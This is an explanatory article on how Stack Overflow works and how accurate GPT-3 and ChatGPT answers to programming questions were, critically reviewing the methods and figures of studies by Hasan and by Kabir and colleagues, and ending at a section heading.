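# Automated question answering in education: how accurate language models are, and what they did to Stack Overflow and other learning communities

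## How question-and-answer sites work and how an automatic answer is judged

Automated question answering uses a computer program to answer questions asked in ordinary language. In education and programming, that program is now usually a large language model ("model" for short). Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can follow a question with an answer. Before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, students and programmers who got stuck often turned to a question-and-answer site, a public website where users post questions, other users answer, and readers vote on both.

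Stack Overflow, founded by Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky in 2008, is the best-known question-and-answer site for programming. It belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of such sites on many subjects. By June 2025, Stack Overflow held over 24 million questions and 36 million answers. New questions fell from more than 100,000 a month in 2022 to a few thousand a month by early 2026.

### One question, from posting to reuse

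*SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect machine-written answers, reproduces a typical Stack Overflow question about Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. The person asking has recorded a version (a "commit") with the wrong files in it, has not yet sent it to the shared server, and wants to undo the commit.

To ask a question, a person writes a title and a description and adds tags, which are labels such as "git" or "python" that show the subject. In a guide for students, Stack Overflow (2025) advises searching first, keeping the title direct and describing the problem before showing any code. Nervous beginners can use the Staging Ground, where experienced users comment on a draft before it goes public.

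The tags bring the question to people who can answer it. A volunteer who knows Git can watch the Git tag and get emails about new questions as often as every 15 minutes, according to a Stack Overflow guide for software companies. The guide dates from when users asked thousands of questions a day and often got answers within minutes. Other users can also comment to ask for a missing detail or point out a mistake. In the Git case, one user suggests removing the wrong files, adding the right ones and running `git commit --amend`, which replaces the faulty version. The user warns that this is only safe before the version has gone to the server. Questions and answers both count as posts, so a count of posts is always larger than a count of questions.

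Readers then vote on questions and answers. An upvote gives the author 10 points of reputation, the site's rough measure of how far the community trusts a user. A downvote takes away 2 points, and anyone who downvotes an answer loses 1 point. Everyone starts with 1 point, which is enough to ask and answer questions, and users can do more on the site as they earn more points.

The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted, which earns its author 15 points. Only the asker can choose, according to Meta Stack Exchange, the site for questions about the network, and they can change their choice at any time. Acceptance means that the answer worked for the asker personally, according to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* Some askers never return to accept an answer, and some don't move the mark when a better answer arrives later.

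So the accepted answer may not have the highest score. The site awards a Populist badge to the author of a question's top-scoring answer when it has more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scored above 10. Stack Overflow (2026) counted 21 people who earned the badge in February 2026, some for answers that replaced solutions newer software had made obsolete. Researchers still often use the accepted answer as the human standard for judging a model, mainly because it is easy to find in the data.

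Suppose a second user asks the same Git question in other words. The two questions may count as duplicates if the same answers would serve both. Under the rules in Stack Overflow's *I Move to Close This Question* (2008), a single user with 3,000 reputation points could close a question. Closing a question stops new answers but still allows edits and comments. According to Meta Stack Exchange, Stack Overflow now requires three votes, though a moderator, or a user with a gold badge in the relevant tag, can close a duplicate alone. The closed copy usually stays online with a link to the other question, since people who need the answer may search for it in different words, according to the same site.

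Users have long closed other questions too, such as those that are very broad or invite opinions. In February 2026, the company began letting everyone ask opinion-based questions. It had also proposed to stop closing questions altogether as part of a redesign, but dropped the redesign after heavy criticism, according to Briefly's *Stack Overflow abandons redesign beta after criticism*.

In the last and longest stage, people with the same problem find the page through a search engine, often years after the asker has left. Spolsky, in Joel on Software's *Announcing Stack Overflow for Teams*, saw this as the format's advantage over chat archives, because a search turns up a question with its answers instead of just a stretch of old conversation. A private exchange with a chatbot leaves no public page.

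### Why people ask, and why strangers answer

A learner can use the site to get help with a particular bug or, without an account, to read what happened when other people had similar bugs. A thread may show three solutions side by side, with comments on why one of them fails, and a student can learn a good deal from the failures.

According to earlier research summarized in *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms...* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2024), people ask questions mostly because they want to know something, but also for social contact and to relieve tension. The paper also lists what puts them off: unpleasant comments, long waits, and not knowing how long a wait will be. Answers within minutes were common, but askers could not count on them. By the paper's figures, users had resolved 69% of the site's 24 million questions by December 2023, leaving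 more than seven million unresolved.

People who answer questions are not paid. Research cited by Hasan and colleagues found that they care more about helping others, returning favours and having an impact than about money or pressure from an employer. Spolsky adds that an answer helps a known person now and is finished once it is marked as accepted, whereas someone who writes documentation hopes it will help somebody one day. The wish for points also motivates people and can affect what they write. There were always few heavy contributors. In August 2012, 443,000 of 1.3 million registered users had answered at least one question, but only about 6,000 had more than 5,000 points.

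Many of these regulars care about the collection as much as about the person asking. In *Stack Overflow Culture*, the programmer Jon Skeet (2018) quotes the site's stated aim of building "a library of detailed answers to every question about programming". Skeet hoped that telling askers about this aim would help, but had doubts. An asker with an assignment due tonight has little reason to care about a library. Closing their question as a duplicate keeps the collection tidy, but can easily feel like a rebuff to a beginner.

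### How a language model produces an answer

To answer a question, the software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is finished. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. According to Hasan and colleagues, that text included Stack Overflow.

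This works well when many people have discussed a problem in similar words, but the basic procedure doesn't include looking up a command in a manual or running the code. An answer can therefore include a command that doesn't exist. In the ChatGPT answer that Ma and colleagues print for the Git question, the recommended command is `git delete commit`, which Git doesn't have. The answer includes numbered steps for using it and an assurance that the changes in the working directory will survive. The command looks like a real one, and the text around it reads like a correct answer. Ma and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

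OpenAI trained ChatGPT further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared the model's answers, and OpenAI tuned the model towards the kind they preferred. This makes answers more useful and more pleasant to read, but it corrects false statements only as far as the people comparing answers notice them.

Studies in this field test different models, sometimes under the same name. Three groups matter here:

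- **text-davinci-003** is a model that OpenAI offered to programmers from late 2022. A program sends it a piece of text and gets a continuation back. Its training data ended in June 2021, and a question and its answer together could take up about 4,000 tokens. Hasan and colleagues tested this model, although they call it ChatGPT.
- **The first ChatGPT** ran on GPT-3.5, a close relative that OpenAI had tuned for conversation. A user could paste an error message back in and ask for another attempt. "GPT-3-class model" is a convenient label for OpenAI's models from 2020 to early 2023, including both of these.
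- **Later models** begin with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. From then on "ChatGPT" in a paper's title can mean either generation. Ma and colleagues, for example, used a GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024. More recent systems can reason at length before they answer, search the web and run code.

An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the model tested, at the time it was tested. A result for text-davinci-003 is good evidence about the answers users got in early 2023, but a poor guide to current ones.

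### Six ways to grade an answer

A small invented example shows why graders disagree. Someone asks how to remove repeated values from a Python list while keeping the remaining values in their original order. The accepted answer is a short loop that copies each value into a new list unless it is already there:

```
result = []
for x in items:
    if x not in result:
        result.append(x)
```

Two automatic answers are much shorter. The first, `list(set(items))`, turns the list into a set, which holds each value once, and then back into a list. Sets do not keep order, so this answer does not meet the condition in the question. The second, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, uses the values as keys of a dictionary. Each key can occur only once, and modern Python dictionaries keep keys in the order they were added.

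**Match with the accepted answer.** A computer can compare the two texts without anyone reading them. One common measure, which Hasan and colleagues apply to code, is cosine similarity. Each text becomes a list of numbers, one per word, where a word weighs more if it is frequent in that text and rare in others. For two such lists A and B,

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The result is 1 when the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. Both short answers score low because neither is worded much like the loop, even though the second is right. A copy of the loop with the word "not" missing would score close to 1, even though it would always return an empty list.

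**Running the code.** For the list [3, 1, 3, 2], the correct result is [3, 1, 2], but the set answer gives [1, 2, 3] in the standard version of Python and fails. For [1, 1, 2, 3], it also gives [1, 2, 3], which is correct by luck, so a test that used only this list would pass it. A grader that checks only whether the code runs without an error would pass it on both lists. Running code also can't test the explanations that many questions on these sites ask for.

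**Checking the documentation.** According to Python's manual, sets are unordered and dictionaries preserve insertion order, which settles this case. The same check shows in a minute that `git delete commit` is not a real command. Checking helps less when the manual is out of date or doesn't cover the question.

**Expert rating.** An experienced programmer who reads the whole question will see the condition about order and reject the set answer if the rule is that an answer must solve the problem as stated. The answer might pass under a looser rule, such as whether it would help the asker. Hasan and colleagues note that a question can have several correct answers depending on the circumstances, and their analysis of a sample of 200 questions took 140 hours. Studies that use expert rating usually report an accuracy rate, which is the share of questions for which graders judged the answer correct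 under the study's rule, so rates from studies with different rules do not measure quite the same thing.

**User preference.** Researchers can show people two answers and ask which they prefer. Someone whose list was already in ascending order might well choose the set answer, since it is the shortest and worked for them.

**Votes** are also preferences, but they come from many people over many years. Readers who arrive from a search for "remove duplicates python" may not care about order, and they could push the answer that uses a set to the top even though sets don't preserve order. Older answers have also had longer to collect votes. There is little voting data on generated answers because Stack Overflow banned them soon after ChatGPT came out.

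These methods measure at least four different qualities, including correctness and completeness. The dictionary answer is correct for the question as asked, but its code stops with an error if the list contains other lists, because Python does not allow lists as dictionary keys. An answer that doesn't mention this is complete enough for the asker, whose list holds only numbers, but may not be for somebody who finds the page next year.

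Readability is separate again. Researchers usually estimate it with a readability score, a formula based on the length of words and sentences. The Flesch Reading Ease score, one of two that Hasan and colleagues use, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Text with a Flesch reading ease score of 60 to 70 suits a ninth-grader, and text scoring below 30 requires a college education. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. "This keeps the order" and "This breaks the order" both score about 97, although at most one can be true of a given piece of code.

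When people choose the answer they prefer, their choice reflects all of these, along with tone, length and speed. How much correctness counts depends on who is choosing. An expert comparing the two short answers would notice that the set loses the list's order, but the person who asked might not notice until they use it on a list that isn't already sorted.

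## GPT-3 on 2,564 Python and JavaScript questions

Hasan and colleagues used most of these grading methods on one set of questions. They collected questions asked on Stack Overflow in 2022, sent them to text-davinci-003 and compared its answers with the accepted human ones. The paper came out in September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4.

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-3's answers were 66% shorter than the human ones, shared 35% more words with the questions, were 25% more positive, and were correct for 71% to 75% of questions. The figures for length and accuracy are fairly reliable, but those for shared words and tone compare only the highest values in each group. One of the paper's readability scores is also higher than its formula allows.

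### From 4,153 questions to 2,564

Hasan and colleagues downloaded questions from 2022 that were tagged Python, JavaScript or TypeScript (a variant of JavaScript) and had an accepted answer containing code. The model's training data ended in June 2021, so it could not have memorised the answers to these questions. It also had no information about software released after that month, which a person answering in 2022 could look up.

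The first download held 4,153 questions, 2,449 on Python and 1,704 on JavaScript or TypeScript. This is a small sample, since users asked 1,336,266 questions on the site in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Hasan and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at these 4,153.

The researchers removed 121 questions whose accepted answer had no code, which left 4,032. They sent each question to GPT-3 once and kept the first response. Some answers were irrelevant and some questions got no real answer, so the researchers dropped every question whose GPT-3 answer was shorter than 20 words, which left 2,693. Removing unreadable answers left 2,564.

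The 20-word rule removed 1,339 of the 4,032 questions put to the model, about a third, because its answers were very short or missing. The rule applied only to the model's answers, so the comparison is between accepted human answers and the two thirds of the model's answers that were long enough to keep.

The rule also inflates the average length of the model's answers, so the true difference in length was probably larger than the paper's figure. The rule's effect on tone and readability is harder to guess. Some of the dropped answers may have been right. For example, the dictionary answer to the list question above, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, is a complete solution but would have failed the test.

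Another imbalance is that every human answer in the final set contains code, which was required for inclusion, while only 1,575 of the model's 2,564 answers do (61%).

### Length, shared words and tone

Hasan and colleagues measured the length of each answer by counting its words after removing stop words, very common words such as "the" and "is". They report most results both as averages and at the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of answers fall below. The 95th percentile therefore describes unusually long or positive answers, and typical ones may look quite different.

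| Measure | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Words, average (JavaScript) | 376 | 139 |
| Words, average (Python) | 340 | 116 |
| Word share, average | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Word share, 95th percentile | 0.048 | 0.065 |
| Polarity, average | 0.022 | 0.076 |
| Polarity, 95th percentile | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Flesch Reading Ease, median | 65.75 | 97.88 |
| Flesch Reading Ease, most common value | 74.88 | 125.29 |
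| Automated Readability Index, median (JavaScript) | 54 | 21.6 |
| Automated Readability Index, median (Python) | 45.2 | 18.6 |

The model's average answer was 63% shorter for JavaScript and 66% shorter for Python, so the headline figure for length is sound. The researchers capped the model's output at 512 to 2,048 tokens, depending on the length of the question, and this may have cut off a few long answers. The cap can't explain a gap this large, since 95% of the model's answers had fewer than 300 counted words.

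Hasan and colleagues treat the model's shorter answers as an advantage. They also found that the length of its answers depended little on the length of the questions (a correlation of 0.14, against 0.24 for people), and took this as a sign that it could pick out the main point of a long text. A model that gave short, general answers to everything could produce the same correlation. The answers were certainly shorter in part because they contained less code. At the 95th percentile, the model produced about a third as much code as people did, and its code was hardly longer when the question contained a lot of code.

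**Word share** measures how far an answer repeats the vocabulary of the question:

word share = words found in both question and answer ÷ words in the answer

The 35% figure comes from the 95th percentile, where 0.065 is 35% more than 0.048. On average the difference was larger, at 59%. But the formula divides by the length of the answer, so shorter answers score higher. If a 100-word answer has five words in common with the question, its word share is 0.05. A 50-word answer with the same five words has a share of 0.10.

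Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives roughly eight words shared with the question in a human answer and four in one of the model's. The model's share is higher because its answers contain fewer other words. In the discussion, this higher share becomes a claim that the model's answers contain "35% more words", which can't be true of answers that are 66% shorter.

**Polarity** is a score for how positive or negative a text is, from −1 to 1. The paper gives this formula:

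polarity = (positive words − negative words) ÷ all words

Hasan and colleagues calculated the sentiment score with TextBlob, a Python package that first removes stop words and other words it treats as irrelevant. One "great" can therefore give a long, otherwise neutral answer a high score. This affects short answers more because they have fewer scored words to average, so more of them get extreme scores. A comparison at the 95th percentile favours the shorter texts even if the tone is the same.

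The 25% is again a difference at that percentile, between 0.40 and 0.32. The averages are 0.076 for the model and 0.022 for humans. The model's average is more than three times as high only because the human average is so close to zero. The two averages differ by 0.054 on a scale two points wide, and both are close to neutral.

The model's answers were probably a little more positive, but readers would be unlikely to notice. The result is also weak evidence about rudeness, which Hasan and colleagues give as a reason for leaving Stack Overflow, because people complain mostly about the comments under their questions and the study scored only accepted answers. Sentiment scoring can also count a sentence such as "your index is wrong" as negative even if its author meant it politely.

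The researchers also measured subjectivity, or how much opinion a text contains, and found no notable difference. They give a range of 0.25 to 0.425 for both groups and a median above 0.425, but a median can't lie outside the range.

### Why the readability scores fail

The Flesch Reading Ease score, whose formula appears in the previous section, combines words per sentence with syllables per word and is higher for easier texts. The paper's other readability score, the Automated Readability Index (ARI), estimates the American school grade a reader needs, so a higher score means a harder text. It uses characters instead of syllables:

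ARI = 4.71 × (characters ÷ words) + 0.5 × (words ÷ sentences) − 21.43

A score of 14 or more requires a college education.

The model's answers did better on both, but the numbers themselves can't be right. The easiest possible text for the Flesch formula has one word in every sentence and one syllable in every word. It scores

206.835 − 1.015 × 1 − 84.6 × 1 = 121.22

and no text can score more. Yet 125.29 is the most common score that Hasan and colleagues report for the model's answers. With ten words to a sentence, a text would need 0.84 syllables per word to reach it.

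The most likely explanation is that the program counted items with no syllables as words. Hasan and colleagues used NLTK, a Python package whose standard tool for splitting text treats commas and brackets as separate items. An error like this would also raise scores that look possible, including the model's median of 97.88. That score would mean an average eleven-year-old could easily read the text, which seems implausible for a typical explanation of a Python bug.

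The ARI results have a different problem. The median for human JavaScript answers is 54, which would stand for the 54th year of schooling. English words average roughly five characters, so the formula gives

54 = 4.71 × 5 + 0.5 × (words ÷ sentences) − 21.43

and therefore about 104 words per sentence. Even with six characters per word, the sentences would have 94 words each. Programmers don't write like that on Stack Overflow. The model's median of 21.6 for JavaScript implies sentences of about 39 words, which is also far too long.

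The missing words and sentences probably have to do with code, all of which Hasan and colleagues deleted before they calculated the scores. Suppose an answer reads "Use a set here:", followed by some code, then "If you need the order, use a dictionary instead:", more code, and finally "Both are faster than your loop." A reader sees three short pieces of text. Without the code, a program that looks for full stops finds one sentence of 19 words. This raises the ARI by more than six school grades, although the words are the same. Lists and headings have the same effect because they often lack full stops too.

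All the human answers contained code and many of the model's did not. The human answers therefore had more interruptions and would get worse scores even if the sentences were equally clear. This could account for much of the gap in the ARI, but we can't tell how much without the texts.

The two scores also contradict each other. A text with 100 words in every sentence can't score above 20.7 on the Flesch scale, yet the median human answer scored 65.75. The Flesch scores put the typical human answer at a ninth-grade reading level and the model's at a lower grade, while the ARI puts both above college level. The model's most common Flesch score was 67% higher than the human one for JavaScript but 7% lower for Python, so its advantage isn't consistent across languages.

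Better counting would solve only part of this problem. Researchers developed such formulas for ordinary prose, like that in school books, and the formulas don't account for what the reader already knows. "JavaScript" has ten letters and three syllables, so it makes a sentence harder by either formula, but nobody asking a JavaScript question has trouble reading it. Short, common words like "closure" and "promise" have technical meanings in JavaScript that can prevent a beginner from understanding an answer. To find out which answers are easier to understand, researchers would have to test learners' understanding after they read them.

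### Accuracy: 146 correct answers to 200 questions

For the accuracy test, Hasan and colleagues picked 100 JavaScript and 100 Python questions at random. The first author, who had nine years' experience with JavaScript and five with Python, graded the model's answers. An answer counted as correct if it met any one of these conditions:

- It proposed the same solution as the accepted answer.
- It matched another answer that users had upvoted.
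- Its code produced the desired result when the grader ran it.
- The software's documentation supported it.

Unanswered questions counted as incorrect. The model answered 82 of the JavaScript questions, 71 correctly, and 95 of the Python questions, 75 correctly.

| | JavaScript | Python | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 177 of 200 |
| Correct | 71 | 75 | 146 |
| Accuracy, all questions | 71% ± 9 | 75% ± 8 | 73% ± 6 |
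| Accuracy, answered questions | 87% ± 7 | 79% ± 8 | 82% ± 6 |

The paper gives only the accuracy for all questions. The rates for answered questions follow from its counts, and the margins of error, in percentage points, come from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the accuracy rate and n is the number of questions. For JavaScript, 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 100) is 0.089, or about nine percentage points.

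A user with a question had about a 73% chance of getting a correct answer from GPT-3. When it did give an answer, that answer was correct about 82% of the time, so roughly one answer in six was wrong. That error rate is high for beginners, who may be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

The model did slightly better on Python when all questions are counted, and slightly better on JavaScript when only answered questions are counted. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The difference in how many questions it answered, 95 against 82, would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the paper doesn't explain it.

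The grading itself looks careful. Besides the 140 hours of analysis, the first author spent 80 hours labelling the answers. A second rater, a research assistant, then spent about 200 hours doing the same independently. To measure how well they agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

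Two raters who each passed 73% of answers at random would agree about 61% of the time. With that much chance agreement, the reported kappa of 0.86 would mean that the raters agreed on about 94% of answers. For JavaScript, the first rater accepted 71 answers and the second accepted 69, and after a discussion the second fully adopted the first's view. However, the second rater had learned about the data from the first, and both knew which answers came from the model.

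The rule was fairly generous because an answer with a correct solution could pass even if its explanation was mistaken. That matters to a student who wants to know why the code works. Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and also looked for errors in the explanations.

It is also unclear whether the sample was drawn before or after the 20-word rule removed short answers. Hasan and colleagues describe it as a sample of the entire dataset, which is why it includes questions the model could not answer. A random sample of 200 from all 4,032 questions should include about 66 with model answers under 20 words, but only 23 questions in the sample count as unanswered. If the sample did come from all 4,032, the graders accepted many short replies as real answers, and the rule removed useful material from the text comparison.

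### No human accuracy rate

One of the paper's research questions is whether the model's answers are more accurate than the accepted human ones. The accuracy test can't show this because it used the accepted answers as the standard, so the human answers score 100% by definition. A model answer that was better than the accepted one got the same mark as one that was equally good.

The choice of questions also favours people, because every question in the sample had an answer that the asker had accepted. The model might have solved some of the site's seven million unresolved questions, or failed on nearly all of them. A person deciding where to ask would want to know the chance of getting a correct answer from each source, which for Stack Overflow means also counting the questions that get no answer.

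A fair comparison would sample all new questions, whether or not anyone solved them. Experts would grade the human and model answers without knowing which was which, and an unanswered question would count against Stack Overflow just as it counted against the model. The comparison would also have to include speed, since Hasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which some Stack Overflow users waited up to 400 hours for an answer.

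Despite this, they write in the discussion that they have shown ChatGPT's answers to be "often better than human answers". The test supports a more modest conclusion, though still a remarkable one in early 2023. On questions that people had already solved, a general-purpose model that had never seen them found an acceptable solution nearly three-quarters of the time, with one attempt at each.

### Fourteen professionals, two questions

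Hasan and colleagues also asked 14 software professionals, recruited partly by convenience, to compare human and model answers. All had an engineering degree and at least five years' experience. The survey covered only two questions, one on JavaScript and one on Python. The human answer came first for one question and the model's for the other, to balance out any advantage of position.

The participants rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

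| Statement | Average | Median | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human answer is more accurate | 3.54 | 4 | 4 |
| The human answer is easier to read | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| The human answer is more concise | 2.6 | 3 | 2 |
| The human answer has a better explanation | 2.1 | 3 | 1 |
| The human answer has a better example | 3.1 | 4 | 4 |

According to the paper's summary, 57% preferred the human answers for accuracy and examples, and 65% preferred the model's for readability, conciseness and explanation. An average of 3.54 is possible with 28 whole-number ratings but not with 14, so the table probably combines each person's ratings of both questions.

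The survey agrees with some of the findings at best, although according to the abstract it "validated" them. Participants liked the model's explanations, but the typical readability rating was neutral, even though the Flesch scores put the two kinds of answer several school years apart. Hasan and colleagues suggest that people with degrees find both equally easy to read, which is possible, but the faulty scores are a simpler explanation.

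More participants would narrow the margin of error, which is about 26 percentage points either way for 57% of 14 people, but would not make up for the small number of questions. They would still have judged the same two pairs of answers, and a different two pairs could have produced the opposite result.

The preference for human examples fits the rest of the data, since many of the model's answers had no code. Hasan and colleagues think the lack of code is also why participants found the human answers more accurate. They note that the model often gave no example unless the prompt asked for one, so a user could have fixed this by adding a sentence to the prompt.

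### The "questions" that included answers

The last part of the study covers Stack Overflow activity from September 2021 to September 2023. Hasan and colleagues report 40% fewer new questions, 38% fewer comments and 24% fewer new users in September 2023 than in September 2022.

They took these numbers from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database. To count questions, their query counted every row created in the relevant month in a table called Posts. That table "contains the actual questions and answers" (LaRock, 2018, *Analyzing Stack Overflow Data Directly and with PowerBI*). It also contains tag wikis, the pages that describe tags, according to *Query Basics*, a tutorial for the tool. A query needs the condition `PostTypeId = 1` to count only questions, and the query printed in the paper doesn't include it.

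The counts confirm the mistake. Hasan and colleagues counted between 240,000 and 280,000 "questions" a month from September 2021 to January 2023. In *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats*, the Stack Overflow contributor hopeseekr ran the query with the condition and got 108,563 for November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. The count did not exceed 122,000 in any of the 17 months, so more than half of the paper's "questions" were answers or other posts.

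The 40% is a fall in posts. By hopeseekr's count, questions alone fell 48%, from 102,548 in September 2022 to 53,069 a year later, so the mistake made the decline look smaller. Some of the difference may come from when the posts were counted. Users and moderators keep deleting posts, as PPC Land points out, and Hasan and colleagues counted those from September 2023 before people had had much time to delete them.

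Comments fell by 38%, about as much as the 40% fall in posts, so the number of comments per post was nearly the same in both months. The abstract presents the fall in comments as a sign that patterns of engagement were changing, but although there was less activity overall, there was little sign that users had become less willing to discuss what was posted.

New registrations peaked in April 2022 and did not fall markedly right after ChatGPT's release that November. They dropped in February 2023, recovered in April and May, and stayed below 200,000 a month from June. Posts began to fall in February 2023 and comments in March. Hasan and colleagues suggest that people needed a few months to get used to ChatGPT.

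They note, however, that activity on the site varies with the seasons, and they consider it too early to connect the decline with language models. In a January 2024 thesis version of the study, Hasan also wrote that the fall could not yet be linked to ChatGPT. Comparing one September with the next removes most of the seasonal variation, but not any decline that was already under way. By hopeseekr's count, questions had fallen 13% in the year to September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

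## ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions, and why studies disagree on accuracy

GPT-3 gave an acceptable answer to 73% of the questions in the test by Hasan and colleagues. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) tested the closely related GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and found that only 48% of its answers were free of errors. The results conflict less than they seem to because Hasan and colleagues passed any answer with a working solution, while Kabir and colleagues failed an answer for a single false statement. The teams also chose quite different questions. Later models are more accurate than either.

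### Choosing and grading the answers

Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University started from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow's questions. They ranked the questions by views and took the top 10%, the bottom 10% and a group from the middle. They split each group into questions from before and after ChatGPT's release, then sorted those into conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. A program classified the questions by type from their titles with 78% accuracy, so the researchers checked its labels and discarded the wrong ones. They drew roughly equal numbers from each group, for a total of 517 questions.

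Equal group sizes make comparisons easy, but the sample isn't representative of Stack Overflow. Almost half of the sampled questions date from the few months after ChatGPT's release. The site received a little over 100,000 new questions a month then, so those months account for only about 2% of all its questions.

Two of the researchers pasted each question's title, text and tags into a new ChatGPT conversation and kept the first answer. They then graded the answers sentence by sentence for four qualities:

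- **Correctness:** the answer contains no errors, judged against the accepted answer, official documentation, tutorials and blog posts. One error of any kind makes the whole answer incorrect.
- **Consistency:** the answer agrees with the accepted one in its facts, concepts, terms, code and number of solutions. An answer can be inconsistent and still correct.
- **Comprehensiveness:** the answer deals with every part of the question and gives a complete solution.
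- **Conciseness:** the answer contains nothing repetitive, irrelevant or unnecessary.

At first the two graders often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's. They revised their definitions until agreement reached 0.83 on 20 new answers, then divided the remaining 470 or so between them, so only one person graded each of those.

By these rules, 52% of the answers were incorrect, 78% were inconsistent with the accepted answer, 35% were not comprehensive and 77% were not concise.

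The figures for correctness and consistency together show that at least 26% of all ChatGPT's answers were correct but inconsistent with the human answer, even if every incorrect answer was also inconsistent. That is more than half of the correct answers. Many bugs have several possible fixes, and almost half of the correct debugging answers used different logic or library functions from the human answer.

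### What the errors were

Of the incorrect answers, 54% had conceptual errors, 36% had factual errors, 28% had code errors and 12% had terminology errors. Some answers had more than one kind.

A conceptual error means the answer doesn't fit the question. For example, one person wrote that "the file upload area" on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT replied with advice about file paths and finding the file on the computer, while the human answer was to add an identifier to the input field in the page's code.

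Factual errors include links that don't exist and claims that a function solves a problem when it doesn't. Terminology errors are usually smaller, such as a block of Python code with the header "perl", which is a different language.

Only 2% of the code errors were mistakes in syntax, the kind that a computer reports at once. Wrong logic made up 48%, and wrong or nonexistent functions 39%. In one case, a beginner's C++ program asks for a position in a list of ten numbers and is supposed to stop if the position is outside the list. The program crashes because of this condition, which should let only valid positions through:

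```
if (i >= 0 || i < 10)
```

Every number is either at least 0 or less than 10, so the program tries to use positions that don't exist. The fix is to replace "or" (`||`) with "and" (`&&`). ChatGPT made that replacement in the wrong place, in the later condition that stops the program:

```
if (i < 0 && i >= 10)
```

No number is both below 0 and at least 10, so the program now never stops there and still crashes. ChatGPT's answer even ends with a statement that the new condition can't be met. The answer would count as wrong under any sensible grading rule.

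Accuracy varied more with the popularity and age of the question than with its type:

| Questions | Number | Answers without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed (average 28,751 views) | 179 | 55% |
| Middle group (905 views) | 165 | 46% |
| Least viewed (42 views) | 173 | 42% |
| From before ChatGPT's release | 266 | 53% |
| From after its release | 251 | 42% |
| Conceptual | 175 | 48% |
| How-to | 170 | 47% |
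| Debugging | 172 | 45% |

The differences by popularity and age are statistically significant, but those by type are not. Kabir and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT did better when its training data contained more about a topic. The data may also have included some of the older questions with their answers.

The researchers also tried GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. This doesn't give an accuracy rate for GPT-4, because the sample left out every question that GPT-3.5 had got right.

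### A more confident tone

For a separate analysis of language, Kabir and colleagues took 2,000 random questions and compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. They used LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed categories, and calculated

relative difference = (ChatGPT average − human average) ÷ human average

ChatGPT used 83% fewer fillers such as "you know" than people did, 34% fewer words for negative emotions and 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps". It scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, influential language. It did not use significantly more words of certainty, such as "always", so its confident tone probably came more from hedging less. Kabir and colleagues also noticed phrases like "this will certainly fix it" in its answers, and found that people warned more often about a solution's side effects.

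A second program, trained on Stack Overflow posts, rated 85% of ChatGPT's answers and 73% of the human ones as positive. The exact shares mean little, because another program gave very different results. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, used it on answers from the same model, and it rated 97% of them and 96% of the human answers as neutral. Both teams found few negative answers from either ChatGPT or humans.

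### Twelve programmers and the errors they missed

To see whether people notice the errors, Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 programmers by word of mouth. Eleven were students, and all 12 had at least three years' programming experience. The researchers chose eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human one in random order and in the same format, without being told which was which.

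The participants had 20 minutes. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Most didn't finish, and the whole group rated 56 pairs of answers.

The participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. That is only a little better than random guessing, which would miss about half, even though checking the answers was their task. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors. With only 12 participants, the researchers would probably have detected only a strong link.

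Another reason the 39% is rough is that it is based on only five incorrect answers, so one unusually convincing answer could have raised it a lot.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They rated the human answers higher for correctness, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21, and about the same for comprehensiveness. Four participants liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

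Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were incorrect. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been incorrect. The difference is only about three answers out of roughly 20. Still, there is no sign that participants chose ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

They also correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, mostly from its style and length. Their opinions of ChatGPT may therefore have affected their ratings, even though the researchers had hidden the source.

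### Accepted answers can fail too

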